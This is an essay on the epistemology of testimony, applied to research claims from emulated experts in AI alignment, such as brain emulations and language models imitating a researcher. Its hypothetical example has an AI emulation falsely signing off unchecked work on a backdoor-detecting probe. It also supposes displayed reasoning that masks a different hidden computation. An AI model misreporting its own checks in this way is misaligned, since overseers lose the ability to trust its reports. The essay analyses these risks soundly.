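# Assurance and evidential views of testimony applied to research claims from an emulated expert

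## Emulated researchers and the question of their word

Testimony is a statement that something is so, which someone else takes as a reason to believe it. Most of what anyone knows about history, medicine or distant places comes from testimony. Philosophers who study it ask where its warrant comes from. Warrant is whatever makes a belief justified, or good enough to count as knowledge if it is true. A chemist who has run an assay can base her belief on the result, while someone who reads about it in a journal has only her written statement and, at most, some idea of who she is.

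Working scientists are in the reader's position for most of what they use, as the philosopher John Hardwig stressed in 1985. AI systems now produce some of the statements they rely on. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) ask what justifies trust in AI systems that curate information and increasingly take part in research. They record a dispute over whether such systems have justified beliefs, or intend to communicate anything, in the way people do. The definition of testimony above depends on what the hearer does with a statement, so it does not settle that dispute.

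A harder case arises when someone builds a system to stand in for a particular researcher whose word her colleagues already accept. The original is the human researcher, and the emulation is a system built to reason or answer as she would, whether its builders copied her brain or trained a model on her behaviour and writing. The recipient is the person or team deciding whether to accept what the emulation says. The recipient had good grounds for believing the original, but it is far from obvious that those grounds also justify believing the emulation.

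### Why copy a researcher

The idea comes from AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Alignment research is hard to delegate because a team cannot safely use results it is unable to check from an AI system that may not be loyal, and it soon runs out of people it trusts to do the work instead. Copying a trusted person seems to avoid both problems. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a sceptical memo from 2026, says the most common proposal for using brain emulations is to duplicate trusted individuals and run them at digital speed through a critical period.

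Paul Christiano's version is the most abstract. Pace quotes the set-up in *Humans Consulting HCH*. A man called Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine to consult. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. If a question is too big for one person, he can split it and pass the parts along. HCH is a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". The idea figures mainly in discussions of iterated amplification, a proposal for training AI systems in rounds, where a person helped by the current system provides the target for the next one.

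Christiano offered HCH as a precise way of specifying a person's considered judgement, not as a design for a system to build. Any real version would replace the perfect imitator with a trained predictor, and he was unsure whether the result would keep the predictor's full ability, or whether it would still reflect the human's judgement.

HCH helps distinguish fidelity, which is how often the emulation gives the answer the original would have given, from reliability, which is how often what a speaker says is true. HCH has perfect fidelity by stipulation, but if Hugh would get a question wrong even with the help of all his copies, HCH gets it wrong too.

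In February 2023, Conjecture, an alignment start-up in London, took another route with *Cognitive Emulation*, which proposes systems that are "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess." The emulation is meant to be "logical", not physical. Neural networks or ordinary code may carry out a given step, so long as the output is what a human mind would logically produce and nothing unaccounted for goes on in the background. Conjecture calls computation that works without anyone knowing why "Magic", and wants as little of it as possible, with a record of where the rest is. As a test, replacing the humans in any scheme that relies on them with these systems should not drastically change how the scheme behaves. One use Conjecture hopes for is speeding up alignment research.

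Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023), published that July, adds that users would be able to read the system's steps in plain language and correct them. Both texts describe emulating human reasoning in general rather than that of a particular person. Such a system would still have human failings. One commenter on the February post doubted its premise that people know how to build safe institutions out of humans, citing the conduct of AI companies as a counterexample.

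Whole brain emulation is the oldest and most literal of the three proposals. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in their roadmap *Whole Brain Emulation*, describe it as scanning a particular brain in detail and building a software model so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way. A footnote formally distinguishes emulation from simulation. Let a system have a state x(t) that changes under inputs I by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and let its outputs be O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with its own rule F, simulates the first if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and produces the same outputs within a tolerance, by whatever internal process. It emulates the first if, in addition, F is the same rule as f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of states, so that it produces those outputs through the same internal process.

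Brains are probably chaotic and noisy, so two runs from almost identical starting points would drift apart. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore ask only that an emulation stay within the range of what the original might have done under the same noise. A researcher asked the same hard question on two different days may give two answers, so a mismatch between her and her emulation is not always a copying error.

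Their roadmap also ranks criteria for success. An "individual brain emulation" behaves more like one particular brain than like any other and keeps most of its memories and skills. The roadmap lists three higher levels but mostly does not discuss them: an emulation that can fill a human job and, in the limit, fool people who know the original; one that has conscious experience; and one that is the original, or a continuation of her. A recipient who only wants research done needs the job-filling level. The assurance view makes a separate question pressing, namely whether an emulation that falls short of the higher levels could take responsibility for a claim.

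### What exists in 2026

Nobody has emulated a human or mouse brain. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) write in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that the largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole brain. Of the roughly 16,000 neurons identified in it, people had fully proofread 104. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once with every spike resolved. A modeller would need such recordings to check that a copied brain runs as the living one did.

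The closest thing to a successful brain emulation is that of a fruit fly, though the headlines overstated it. In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems announced that it had connected an emulated fly brain to a virtual body, which walked, groomed and fed. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the brain model rests on work that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024, and Eon had not released the new part, the link between brain and body.

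*Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, reports that the measured map behind that model supplies only which neurons connect and at how many points. A separate machine-learning model predicted the chemical type of each synapse, and the modellers gave every neuron the same firing threshold and time constants because nobody can measure these cell by cell. Activating the model's sugar-sensing neurons still spreads activity, a few synapses later, to the motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis. In live flies, experimenters activated the cells that the model had identified, and some of its predictions held while others failed.

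Hobbyists then connected maps of the fly brain to video games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined the code where he could find it and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". The Beat Saber demonstration had overlearned a single music track and made little use of what the virtual fly could see, so a performance can be convincing even when the process behind it falls far short of what it suggests.

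People in the field estimate that a working human emulation is decades away. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Maximilian Schons finds it plausible that today's readers will live to see one. His optimistic estimate, quoted in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, is the late 2040s at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. That estimate depends on earlier success with small brains, and the work could overrun by 20 to 50 years. Schons took up the subject hoping that it would help contain the risks of advanced AI, but he now says he is less certain that it would.

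The memo is even more pessimistic. Most existing models hold the strength of each synapse fixed, so they cannot learn or form memories, and their behaviour may stay plausible for only seconds or minutes. An emulated researcher built this way would lose track of her analysis before finishing it. Adding the missing learning rules is also risky, because drugs and small genetic differences can change how a person thinks, and slightly wrong rules could produce someone "effectively drunk or insane". The memo also estimates the running cost at $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. This is a rough calculation made with the help of an AI model, but it would have to be far too high for emulations to be cheap labour.

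Anyone with enough of a person's writing can already train or prompt a language model to answer in that person's manner, and researchers have begun to measure how closely such models match the people they imitate.

### Three kinds of emulation

The proposals and the technology together suggest three kinds of system, which give a recipient quite different things to go on.

An answer imitator is a language model trained or prompted to answer as one person would. Zanichelli and colleagues use the example of a model trained on someone's diary. The model picks up the writer's style and opinions, but a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely make up a plausible one, whereas a true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. They therefore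 call the diary model a simulation, not an emulation. This report keeps the wider usage because a recipient may hear any of the three described as "an emulation of her". But their worry applies with some force to research, because a new result is, almost by definition, something the original person has not written down, which makes it more like the missing memory than the contents of the diary.

A step imitator is a model trained to reproduce a researcher's working steps as well as her conclusions. Its builders might train it on her notebooks, code history and discarded drafts, and it would set out its work in the order she would: choose a baseline, look for leaks in the data, rerun the odd result. This applies Conjecture's idea to one researcher, although neither of the company's 2023 texts presents a working system of this kind. The recipient can read the steps, but they help less if they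 only resemble hers while some other computation produces the answer. Conjecture's design tries to rule out that sort of hidden activity.

The third kind is a faithful brain emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues measure faithfulness separately, by how well a model's predictions match the biological brain, so a model can meet their minimum standard for an emulation and still score badly on faithfulness. Even a faithful emulation would be opaque. Sandberg and Bostrom expect that engineers could build an emulation from low-level detail without understanding how the whole produces thought. Conjecture argues that people who regard brain emulations as safe are trusting the process that made them, because the emulation itself is a black box.

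Some systems will combine emulation with imitation. The memo discusses cutting costs by training a cheaper neural network on a brain emulation's output. If the training data were only the emulation's outward behaviour, the network would be an answer imitator trained on an unusually good source.

### A finding and a sign-off

I will use one example for all three kinds. A researcher works on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. Her team trusts her, with good reason, after years of working together. Her emulation sends the team a report on a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity. The probe is meant to detect backdoors, hidden behaviours that stay dormant until a particular trigger appears in the input. The emulation reports that the probe catches at least 95% of planted backdoors, and adds, "I have checked this analysis and you can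 build on it." The team cannot redo the work and must decide whether to rely on the probe to screen its next model.

The 95% claim is a finding, a result the emulation reports about the subject under study. Its truth depends on the probe and the backdoors, whoever reports it. The second line is a sign-off, a statement that work has been checked and may be relied on. In it, the emulation partly describes its own conduct and partly invites the team to act.

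The two can fail separately. An answer imitator might close its report with those words without checking anything, because the original always closes hers that way. The sign-off would then be false, even though it accurately predicts what she would write. The 95% figure might still be right.

Fidelity and reliability also differ for the finding. Suppose the original is right in 90% of claims like this one, and her emulation gives the answer she would have given 90% of the time. The emulation's reliability could then be anywhere between 80% and 100%. It is 80% if every mismatch replaces a true answer with a false one, and 100% if every mismatch corrects one of her errors. So even with confidence in her and a good score for likeness, the team does not yet know how often the emulation is right.

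Two main views explain what could entitle the team to believe what the emulation writes. On an evidential view, such as reductionism, a statement supports belief only as evidence that it is true, and for a reductionist that evidence comes mainly from the speaker's observed reliability. On the assurance view, a speaker who takes responsibility for the truth of a claim gives the hearer a reason to believe it other than ordinary evidence.

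## Hardwig on depending on experts in science

If the team accepts the 95% figure, someone else will have all the reasons for its belief. This is epistemic dependence, which means believing something because an expert has the reasons for it, when one does not have those reasons or cannot assess them. Hardwig (1985) begins *Epistemic Dependence* with a list of things he believes without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer, that his car stalls because of its carburettor and that nuclear power plants are not safe enough. He can imagine how he would get the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but he could not do it for all of them in one lifetime.

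### Good reasons at second hand

Suppose that an expert, A, has good reasons to believe some claim p, and that B does not. Hardwig thinks B can still believe p rationally, as long as B has good reasons to think that A has good reasons to believe p. When the researcher herself reports on a probe, she is A and her team is B. The team has not examined her data, but it has good reasons to think that she has examined them and knows how to interpret them.

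B gets such reasons by learning that A has carried out the inquiry that would produce the evidence. A driver can believe a service station attendant who has just checked the oil, even though the attendant is not an expert. Expertise is involved when the inquiry is long and systematic. Hardwig claims only that where sustained inquiry can settle a question, people who have carried it out are less likely to be mistaken than those who have not. He avoids defining experts as people whose views are true, because it would then often be impossible to say who is an expert.

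B may not have done the inquiry, may never be able to do it, and may be unable to judge or even understand A's evidence. Hardwig gives his own belief in relativity physics as an example, having struggled and failed with freshman calculus. He argues that such beliefs can still be rational. In a complex culture, people collectively know far more that bears on any given belief than one person could learn. If rational belief required knowing all of it, individuals would become less rational as their culture learned more, which Hardwig considers absurd.

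This shows that some dependence on experts must be rational, but not which experts B should depend on. Hardwig grants that B can have good reasons to believe p when p is false, and even when A turns out to have had no good reasons.

### Whether an expert's word is evidence

The most disputed claim in the 1985 paper is that B's reasons for believing p are not evidence for p. Hardwig takes evidence for p to be anything that helps establish that p is true. In his view, B's evidence helps establish only that A knows what she is talking about.

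Hardwig gives two arguments. The first is that the case for p is no stronger after B learns of A's evidence than it was before. The second is that a chain of people relying on one another must end with someone who has the evidence, since nobody can establish a claim by investigating who believes it.

In a footnote, Hardwig considers the objection that B's good reasons to think A has good reasons to believe p are themselves evidence for p. Suppose A has evidence for p and another expert, C, has evidence against it. Hardwig says that only A's evidence counts against C's, not B's reasons for siding with A. He adds that B could have good reason to believe A even if there were no evidence for p. But he doesn't insist on denying that B's reasons are "evidence". Most of his argument needs only the weaker claim that B's reasons depend on A's.

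The reply about conflicting experts is not convincing. If B believes p on A's word and then learns that an equally good expert denies p, B should become less confident. Hardwig himself says that a layman should normally suspend belief when experts disagree, which is hard to explain if neither expert's word counts for or against p.

His first argument is partly right. Ward (2016), in *Expert Testimony, Law and Epistemic Authority*, says that "many experts say so" is a poor answer when someone asks what *the* evidence is that smoking causes cancer, but that if they ask what *your* evidence is, it is acceptable to say that the epidemiologists who have studied the question generally agree. When a hundred people read a report on the probe, the scientific case for it doesn't change, but each of them may have a better reason to believe in it.

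Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, therefore proposes that B's good reason to believe that A has good reasons to believe p is itself evidence for p, for B. He also thinks that denying this creates a problem for Hardwig, which Moretti explains in *Evidence of expert's evidence is evidence*. Scientists take many of their premises from other scientists. If testimony is never evidence, an expert who believes p on a colleague's word has no evidence for p. But on Hardwig's account, a layman may believe an expert because her word shows that she has evidence. Hardwig could restrict this explanation to experts who report their own research, but a layman often cannot tell whether an expert is doing so.

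Moretti also offers a proof that expert testimony is ordinarily evidence. Let E be the fact that an expert has asserted p, and let K be the claim that she has evidence strong enough to support believing p. Pr(X | Y) is how confident a rational layperson would be in X after learning Y. The proof needs these conditions:

- Learning E makes K more likely: Pr(K | E) > Pr(K).
- Learning K makes p more likely: Pr(p | K) > Pr(p).
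- Once the layperson knows whether K is true, learning E does not make p less likely: Pr(p | E and K) ≥ Pr(p | K), and Pr(p | E and not-K) ≥ Pr(p | not-K).

It follows from a theorem of William Roche's that Pr(p | E) > Pr(p). The expert's assertion has made p more likely, which is what Moretti takes "counting towards establishing the truth" to mean. He limits the result to natural science and mathematics because an economist who predicts a market crash can help cause one.

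For example, suppose a layperson thinks it 20% likely that the expert has good evidence for p, and thinks p is 95% likely if she does and 40% likely if she doesn't. His confidence in p is then 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.4, or 51%. If hearing her assert p raises his confidence that she has good evidence to 80%, and tells him nothing else, his confidence in p rises to 84%.

An answer imitator in the expert's place would write the same report whether or not anyone had tested the probe. Its report leaves K at 20%, so the first condition fails and p stays at 51% unless the report supports p in another way. The imitator predicts what the researcher would say, so if her hunches about probes are better than chance, Pr(p | E and not-K) is higher than Pr(p | not-K). The team would then have some evidence that the probe works, as it would from a good forecast, even though nobody had tested it. A researcher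 who published such a hunch as a measurement would commit misconduct even if the number were right.

Moretti considers one way to defend Hardwig, which is to read him as talking about evidence for the scientific community as a whole. On this reading, testimony passes reasons around the community without adding to its evidence. Moretti accepts that this could make Hardwig's claim true, but thinks it also makes the claim much less interesting, since people who call an expert's testimony evidence rarely mean evidence for the whole community. The reading still has some interest for the team because it separates whether the team has any reason to believe in the probe from whether anybody has tested it.

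### Checking up on the expert

Hardwig argues that checking the expert does little to remove dependence. A layman can expose only the more obvious quacks, because he would have to know what doctors know to confirm that his doctor is incompetent. He can ask other physicians about a cardiologist, but then he is relying on them. This makes the formula longer, since B now depends on C's reasons for thinking that A's reasons are good. If the team asks a second copy of the emulation to vouch for the first, it adds a link of this sort, and the second copy probably has the same blind spots as the first.

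Hardwig concludes that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. A layman can raise objections, but only people with the expert's training can judge whether an objection is any good. He says that even a lesser expert's opinion is better than the layman's own.

This is too strong. Ward distinguishes strong deference, which means believing a claim exactly as firmly as the expert professes to, from weak deference, which means treating her opinion as evidence and weighing it by how likely she is to be right. He thinks that courts, and anyone else who must justify a belief publicly, should defer only weakly. He sees laymen's need for experts to check other experts as a reason for caution, since practitioners in a field may certify one another when nobody has rigorously tested its assumptions. In one English murder trial, a witness who claimed expertise in ear-prints told the jury he was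 "absolutely convinced" that a mark on the victim's window came from the defendant's ear. DNA in the mark later turned out not to be the defendant's.

Ward also points out that an opinion can be more likely to be true than one's own guess but still not likely enough to believe. If the team's guesses about probes are right 50% of the time and the emulation's are right 70%, the team does better to adopt the emulation's view. But it would still be reckless to screen the next model with a probe that has a 30% chance of not working as described.

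Hardwig does allow a layman one kind of reason for refusing to defer, which is doubt about the expert as a person. The expert may have an interest in the outcome, be lying, be covering for colleagues, or be refusing to admit a mistake because it would damage her standing. Students learn to treat such *ad hominem* arguments as fallacies, and these arguments matter little among peers, who can test the expert's argument themselves and will detect a colleague's bias. A layman has to accept or reject the argument largely based on who is making it, so the expert's honesty matters much more to him.

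The team is in the layman's position when it reads the emulation's analysis. It may not be able to judge whether a statistical correction in the report was appropriate, but it can ask whether the system had access to the probe, or whether its builders rewarded it for sounding certain. Hardwig's examples of such questions nearly all concern motives, such as vanity and loyalty, and an answer imitator may have no motives. The team's doubts would instead be about how the system works and what it did before it wrote the report.

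### Knowledge spread across a team

Scientists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's main example is an article in *Physical Review Letters* with 99 authors, reporting an experiment on charmed particles at the Stanford Linear Accelerator. William Bugg, one of the 99, explained to him how such an experiment works. Once the experiment had funding, making equipment and improving the accelerator took about 50 person-years. About 50 physicists then spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting data. The experimenters split into five regional groups to analyse the data. They looked at 2.5 million pictures and measured 300,000 interesting events, among which they found 47 charm events. One group of 40 physicists and technicians spent about 60 person-years on roughly a third of the data.

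Many coauthors of such an article do not know how their colleagues arrived at a given number in it. All 99 in this case were experimentalists, and none could have made the changes to theory that the result might require. Most theorists could not have run the experiment, and neither group could have built the equipment. Nobody would have gained anything by trying to do the whole job alone, since Bugg expected another group to have a considerably better technique within three years.

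Hardwig admits that this is an extreme case, but the dependence itself is ordinary. Scientists rarely repeat an experiment unless it is important and something about it seems fishy, and most footnotes that cite earlier work are appeals to authority. He reduces the pattern to five people:

- A knows that m.
- B knows that n.
- C knows that A knows that m, and that if m is true, so is o.
- D knows that B knows that n, that C knows that o, and that if n and o are true, so is p.
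- E knows that D knows that p.

A version with the probe might run as follows. A planted the backdoors and knows that they work (m). B ran the probe and knows how many of the networks on A's list it flagged (n). C infers from A's work that the list is a correct answer key (o). D combines B's count with C's answer key and concludes that the probe catches at least 95% of planted backdoors (p). E leads the team and reads D's report. D has neither planted a backdoor nor run the probe, and nobody in the group has personally established everything that p depends on.

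Hardwig asks whether anyone knows that p. He thinks that denying it would mean denying that most cooperative science produces knowledge, though he leaves that option open to a sufficiently courageous philosopher. If p is known, he sees two possibilities. Either D and E know p vicariously, without possessing the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding what they know, or no individual knows p and the knower is the community of all five. He suspects that many philosophers would find the second easier to accept, since it keeps the old idea that a knower must have the evidence. To accept it, they would have to give up the equally old idea that knowers are individuals.

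Anyone who accepts Almassi's reply need not make either revision. E can then have evidence for p, namely that a competent colleague vouches for it, and can know p in the way people know most things they have read. But Almassi's reply cannot make up for a missing measurement. If B never ran the probe, D has no count to use, and E's belief has no basis, however carefully C and D reasoned.

### Whether the emulation has done the inquiry

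Hardwig requires the chain to end with someone who has the evidence, so the team can ask where it ends. It ended with the researcher when she reported her own results, but it might end in several places when her emulation reports.

Some of what the emulation says may come from work the expert did before she was copied. If she once measured how often a standard probe misses a backdoor, and the emulation repeats the figure, she is still the one who has the evidence, and the emulation is only relaying her result. The team then mostly needs the emulation to reproduce her answer accurately, because her inquiry supports that answer.

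The 95% figure is new, and she has never tested this probe, so the chain cannot end with her, however faithful her emulation is. Either the emulation (or something it used) tested the probe, or nobody did. An answer imitator that only writes text has not tested it. The same model might have a good claim to have done so if its builders let it run code and it ran the probe on the test networks, though its result would then depend more on the experiment than on its resemblance to her. With a step imitator, the team needs to know whether the system carried out the steps it wrote down. A faithful brain emulation could do the inquiry much as she would, but only if it had access to the test networks.

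Whether AI systems have justified beliefs is disputed, which raises a further difficulty because the chain has to end with someone who has the evidence. Hardwig's community alternative partly avoids this difficulty. Physicists already rely on detectors to record events no human has seen, without supposing that the detectors know anything. If the emulation's tests left records that some competent person could examine, the community would have its evidence even if the emulation counts only as an instrument. The team would then depend on an instrument and the people who can vouch for it, rather than on a colleague.

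### Whether science needs trust

Hardwig added a case from mathematics to the one from physics in *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991). Ward summarises both as inquiries so complex that no individual knows all the reasons for the conclusion. Hardwig also turned his earlier formula into a principle of testimony: if B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe p, then B has good reasons to believe p. A matching principle for knowledge holds that if B knows that A knows p, then B knows p.

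Hardwig thought these principles needed defending. He argued that anyone who rejects them must say that there is no knowledge in fields with too much evidence for one person, or that a person can know something while ignoring most of the best evidence for it, or that only groups know such things. Kappel (2014), in *Believing on Trust*, finds this defence puzzling, because the principle for knowledge follows from two widely accepted assumptions. The first is that nobody can know what is false, so if A knows p, p is true. The second is that people know what follows from things they know, at least when they see that it follows. So if B knows that A knows p, B can work out that p is true.

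Kappel also worries that nothing in this reasoning involves trust, since B has no need to trust A if he already knows that she has good reasons. Kappel thinks Hardwig was really interested in a harder and more common situation, where members of a research group do not have enough evidence to know that their colleagues have done their parts properly. Hardwig says scientists in that situation have "no alternative to trust", including trust in one another's character.

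A scientist of trustworthy character reports her beliefs truthfully, competently and conscientiously. She must also judge her own limits well, so that she actually has good reasons when she thinks she does. Hardwig doubted that self-interest was enough to make scientists behave this way, since colleagues detect too little misconduct and often deal with one another too few times for cheating to be against a scientist's interest.

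An emulation could inherit some of these qualities without the others. It could share her opinions and still be a poor judge of where her knowledge stops, like the diary model that makes up a childhood memory. For research, that judgment may be the most dangerous quality to lose, because it is safe to believe a scientist who says she has checked something partly because she readily admits when she hasn't.

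Machery (2025), in *Science Without Trust*, rejects Hardwig's conclusion. He defines trusting a scientist as thinking and acting on the assumption that she *has* good reasons for what she reports. Relying on her means assuming only that she *can* have good reasons and is trying to. A baseball manager relies on his best hitters, but he would be foolish to assume that any given swing will connect, since even they fail more often than they succeed. A lost hiker may follow an unsure stranger's directions but will ask again on meeting someone else. Machery accepts that most scientists do trust their collaborators, but he argues that science would carry on if they stopped, provided that they chose whom to rely on by genuine signs of competence and intention.

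He has in mind cases like that of a senior scientist who had been presenting exciting data to others and discovered that a postdoctoral fellow had invented it. She had stopped reviewing his original data once the early results looked good. Machery would advise her to keep collaborating, but to rely on people without assuming that they have succeeded.

This is sensible advice, but it gives up much of what Hardwig wanted to explain. Someone who merely relies on a report believes only that it might be true. If a conclusion needs ten results from ten colleagues, each independently 95% likely to be right, the chance that all ten are right is about 60%. A group that merely relies on such reports can still do useful work by repeating the important measurements, but its members could hardly claim to know the conclusion. Machery can accept this because he thinks knowledge is rare in science outside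 its mature branches. Hardwig assumes that scientists do know things and asks how that is possible, so the two disagree partly about what needs explaining.

For the team, reliance would mean using the probe alongside other safeguards and looking for a second test, as the hiker looks for a second informant. The emulation invites more than reliance when it says in its sign-off that the team can build on the work. Reliance also assumes that the speaker is trying to report on the basis of good reasons. Machery does not require the speaker to do this out of goodwill, since self-interest or habit is enough. But an answer imitator produces what the researcher would probably have written, and it isn't clear that this counts as trying to report on the basis of good reasons.

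Leefmann and Lesle, in *Knowledge from Scientific Expert Testimony without Epistemic Trust*, try to do without trust in another way. They point out that an expert needs skill and knowledge, but also needs other people to recognise her as a good informant. They treat the justification of a belief as a declarative speech act, which makes something so by declaring it, as when a chair declares a meeting open. They answer the worry that this makes justification too dependent on who accepts what by arguing that both sides have interests that keep it in check. The non-expert wants true beliefs that he can assert widely, and the expert wants to keep her standing as a good informant.

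If the arrangement works that way, it is vulnerable to the doubts about self-interest that Hardwig raised in 1991. It also fits an emulation poorly, because the emulation gets its standing from the original researcher, and she or its builders may have more to lose than it does if it is wrong. Leefmann and Lesle themselves warn that non-experts can mistake irrelevant properties for signs of expertise. They could easily make that mistake with the researcher's familiar way of writing, because for years it reliably accompanied her expertise.

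### What makes the team's reasons good

Hardwig's formula requires B to have *good* reasons to believe that A has good reasons. He gives examples of such reasons, including credentials and the recommendations of other experts, but neither of his papers offers a theory of what makes them good enough. This gap is clearest in his 1991 summary of how testimony works, which Kappel reproduces. In the summary, B knows that A says that p, and believes that A is speaking truthfully, that she is in a position to have the needed reasons, and that she actually has them when she thinks she does. For each of these three beliefs, Hardwig adds in brackets after "believes", with his own question mark, "and has good reasons to believe?"

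A reductionist would say that B needs good reasons for all three beliefs, and that they have to come from what he has observed of A or of people like her. Alvin Goldman answered Hardwig along these lines, proposing tests that a novice can use to choose between experts, such as comparing their track records. Kappel instead treats trust as a disposition to believe certain sources without inferring anything about them. He thinks it can produce knowledge if it discriminates between good and bad sources and stops when there are signs of trouble. On either account, the team's years with the researcher are grounds for believing her, but they are grounds for believing her emulation only if it retains whatever made her reliable.

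An assurance theorist would say that the formula leaves something out, because it does not require A to tell B anything. B could meet its terms by reading A's private notebook, or by noticing that she had bet her own money on the probe. From the notebook he would learn what she thinks, which could be excellent evidence, but she would not have given him her word. Hardwig holds that B has evidence about A, though his denial that B's reasons are evidence for p can make him sound like an assurance theorist. When the researcher tells her team that the probe works, she gives them her word, and on the assurance view this is a reason they could not have got from the notebook.

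## Reductionist and reliability-based views of testimony

Hardwig did not say what makes the team's reasons for believing the researcher good enough. Philosophers give three answers, which are easily confused. Reductionists think that a hearer's warrant for accepting testimony comes from other sources, chiefly observed evidence that the speaker is reliable. Reliabilists think that the process behind the statement must in fact tend to yield truths, whether or not the hearer has evidence that it does. Non-reductionists think that a hearer may accept testimony without independent evidence of reliability, unless she has reason for doubt.

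Suppose the emulation is right about probes 98% of the time, but it is new and the team knows nothing about its record. A reliabilist, unlike a reductionist, can say the team has warrant for believing the 95% figure. Now suppose the emulation is right only half the time, but the team has seen it correctly answer a run of questions that happened to suit it. A reductionist can say the team has good evidence for trusting the report, while a reliabilist will say the team's belief lacks warrant. A non-reductionist could let the team accept the report in both cases, as long as the team has no reason to doubt it.

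Reliabilism is therefore distinct from the evidential view. Nick Leonard groups it with the assurance view in *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021), since on both accounts something other than evidence justifies the hearer's belief.

### The case for requiring evidence

Hume gives the classic statement of reductionism in *Of Miracles* (1748). He claims that our confidence in witnesses comes from "no other principle than our observation of the veracity of human testimony" and of how regularly the facts match what witnesses report. In his view, we trust reports because we are used to finding that they fit the facts, not because we can see in advance of experience that they must. Experience also teaches us when to hesitate, for instance when witnesses contradict one another, have an interest in what they say, or insist on it too violently.

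The best-known modern version is due to Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*. Her reasoning comes to roughly this:

1. Speakers sometimes assert falsehoods, through error or deceit.
2. So a hearer who knows only that a speaker has asserted p needs a further premise to conclude that p.
3. The premise she needs is that the speaker is trustworthy on this occasion, meaning that if the speaker were to assert p, p would be true.
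4. Whether a speaker is trustworthy on a given occasion depends on her character, her circumstances and her subject, so it could easily be otherwise.
5. A hearer has no right to assume such a thing without evidence.
6. So a hearer may believe p on a speaker's word only if she has independent evidence that the speaker is trustworthy.

In the third step, trustworthiness has to be a fact about the speaker. If the team had run its own test of the probe and got 95%, it would know the emulation's report was true without having learned anything from the emulation.

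Non-reductionists reject the fifth step. Fricker defends it by arguing that if hearers may presume any speaker is trustworthy, then "someone told me so" is a complete defence of a belief, no matter who the speaker was. She thinks any competent user of a language knows too much about how assertions go wrong to want to form beliefs that way.

### The shortage of first-hand evidence

The standard objection is that nobody has enough evidence of the required kind. C. A. J. Coady made it forcefully in 1992. In a passage quoted in the first version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, he points out that "many of us have never seen a baby born", and that many of us have never examined the circulation of the blood or made the observations behind what we believe about the stars. To check that people generally tell the truth about such things, we would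 have to confirm many of them ourselves. If we asked a second person to confirm a report instead, we would need a reason to believe that person too.

Fricker describes how non-reductionists argue from this shortage to default acceptance. People often gain knowledge from testimony, but they generally cannot confirm independently that a speaker is trustworthy. They could gain that knowledge only if they had a right to presume trustworthiness, so they have that right.

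She denies the second premise. She agrees that nobody could show from scratch that testimony in general is reliable, because children acquire their language and their picture of the world by trusting what adults say. But she thinks a hearer only has to justify believing *this* speaker about *this* matter, which is often possible. The hearer may have checked the speaker's earlier claims and found them accurate. The subject also matters, since someone who is wrong about many things can still be believed about what he had for breakfast, and a generally careful person deserves less trust on a notoriously tricky question. This position is called local reductionism, in contrast to global reductionism, the view that testimony as a whole must be justified.

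The strength of the reply depends on what counts as independent evidence. Leonard writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that local reductionists require reasons not based on testimony at all. Fricker requires only that the hearer not rely on a speaker's own testimony when checking that speaker's general trustworthiness. Under the stricter rule, the team could hardly use a colleague's report that the emulation did well on a test, unless the team's trust in the colleague ultimately rested on its own observations. Under Fricker's rule, the team could use the report, but not the emulation's own assurance that it had done well.

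Fricker's rule is more sensible, and it answers the objection. It also gives up much of what readers would expect from "reductionism", since the evidence for trusting one speaker may now rest on the testimony of many others. Fricker accepts this. She thinks people should assess particular beliefs in light of everything else they believe, and should not try to base all their testimony-based beliefs on something other than testimony.

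Local reductionism still has trouble with small children, who seem to learn from their parents before they could have evidence that their parents are reliable. It also has trouble with the traveller who gets directions from a stranger he knows nothing about. Fricker's later work makes an exception for children. Tim Kenyon replies that the traveller can still draw on evidence from the setting.

Psychologists have found that people are not very good at telling when a particular statement is false, though the evidence is disputed. If they are right, watching a speaker for warning signs may give a hearer little protection. An answer imitator makes this problem worse because it reproduces the expert's manner. If she used to write "I'm less sure about the third dataset" when she had doubts, the imitator may write the same sentence when nothing is wrong with the dataset, or leave it out when something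 is.

### Whether the default covers an emulation

Thomas Reid, whose *Inquiry* of 1764 is reprinted in *The Philosophy of Reid*, thought that people trust one another by nature. He held that God gave them a propensity to speak the truth, which he called the principle of veracity, and a matching disposition to believe what others tell them, which he called the principle of credulity. He said that even the greatest liars tell the truth a hundred times for every lie.

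Reid's main argument is that trust in testimony is strongest in childhood and that experience then limits it. If people learned to trust testimony by reasoning from experience, children would instead be the most suspicious and experienced adults the most trusting. He adds that without a natural disposition to trust, "most men would be unable to find reasons for believing the thousandth part" of what others tell them. This disposition explains why people believe testimony, but it supports a *right* to believe it only with the help of the principle of veracity, because trusting others would be disastrous if people generally lied.

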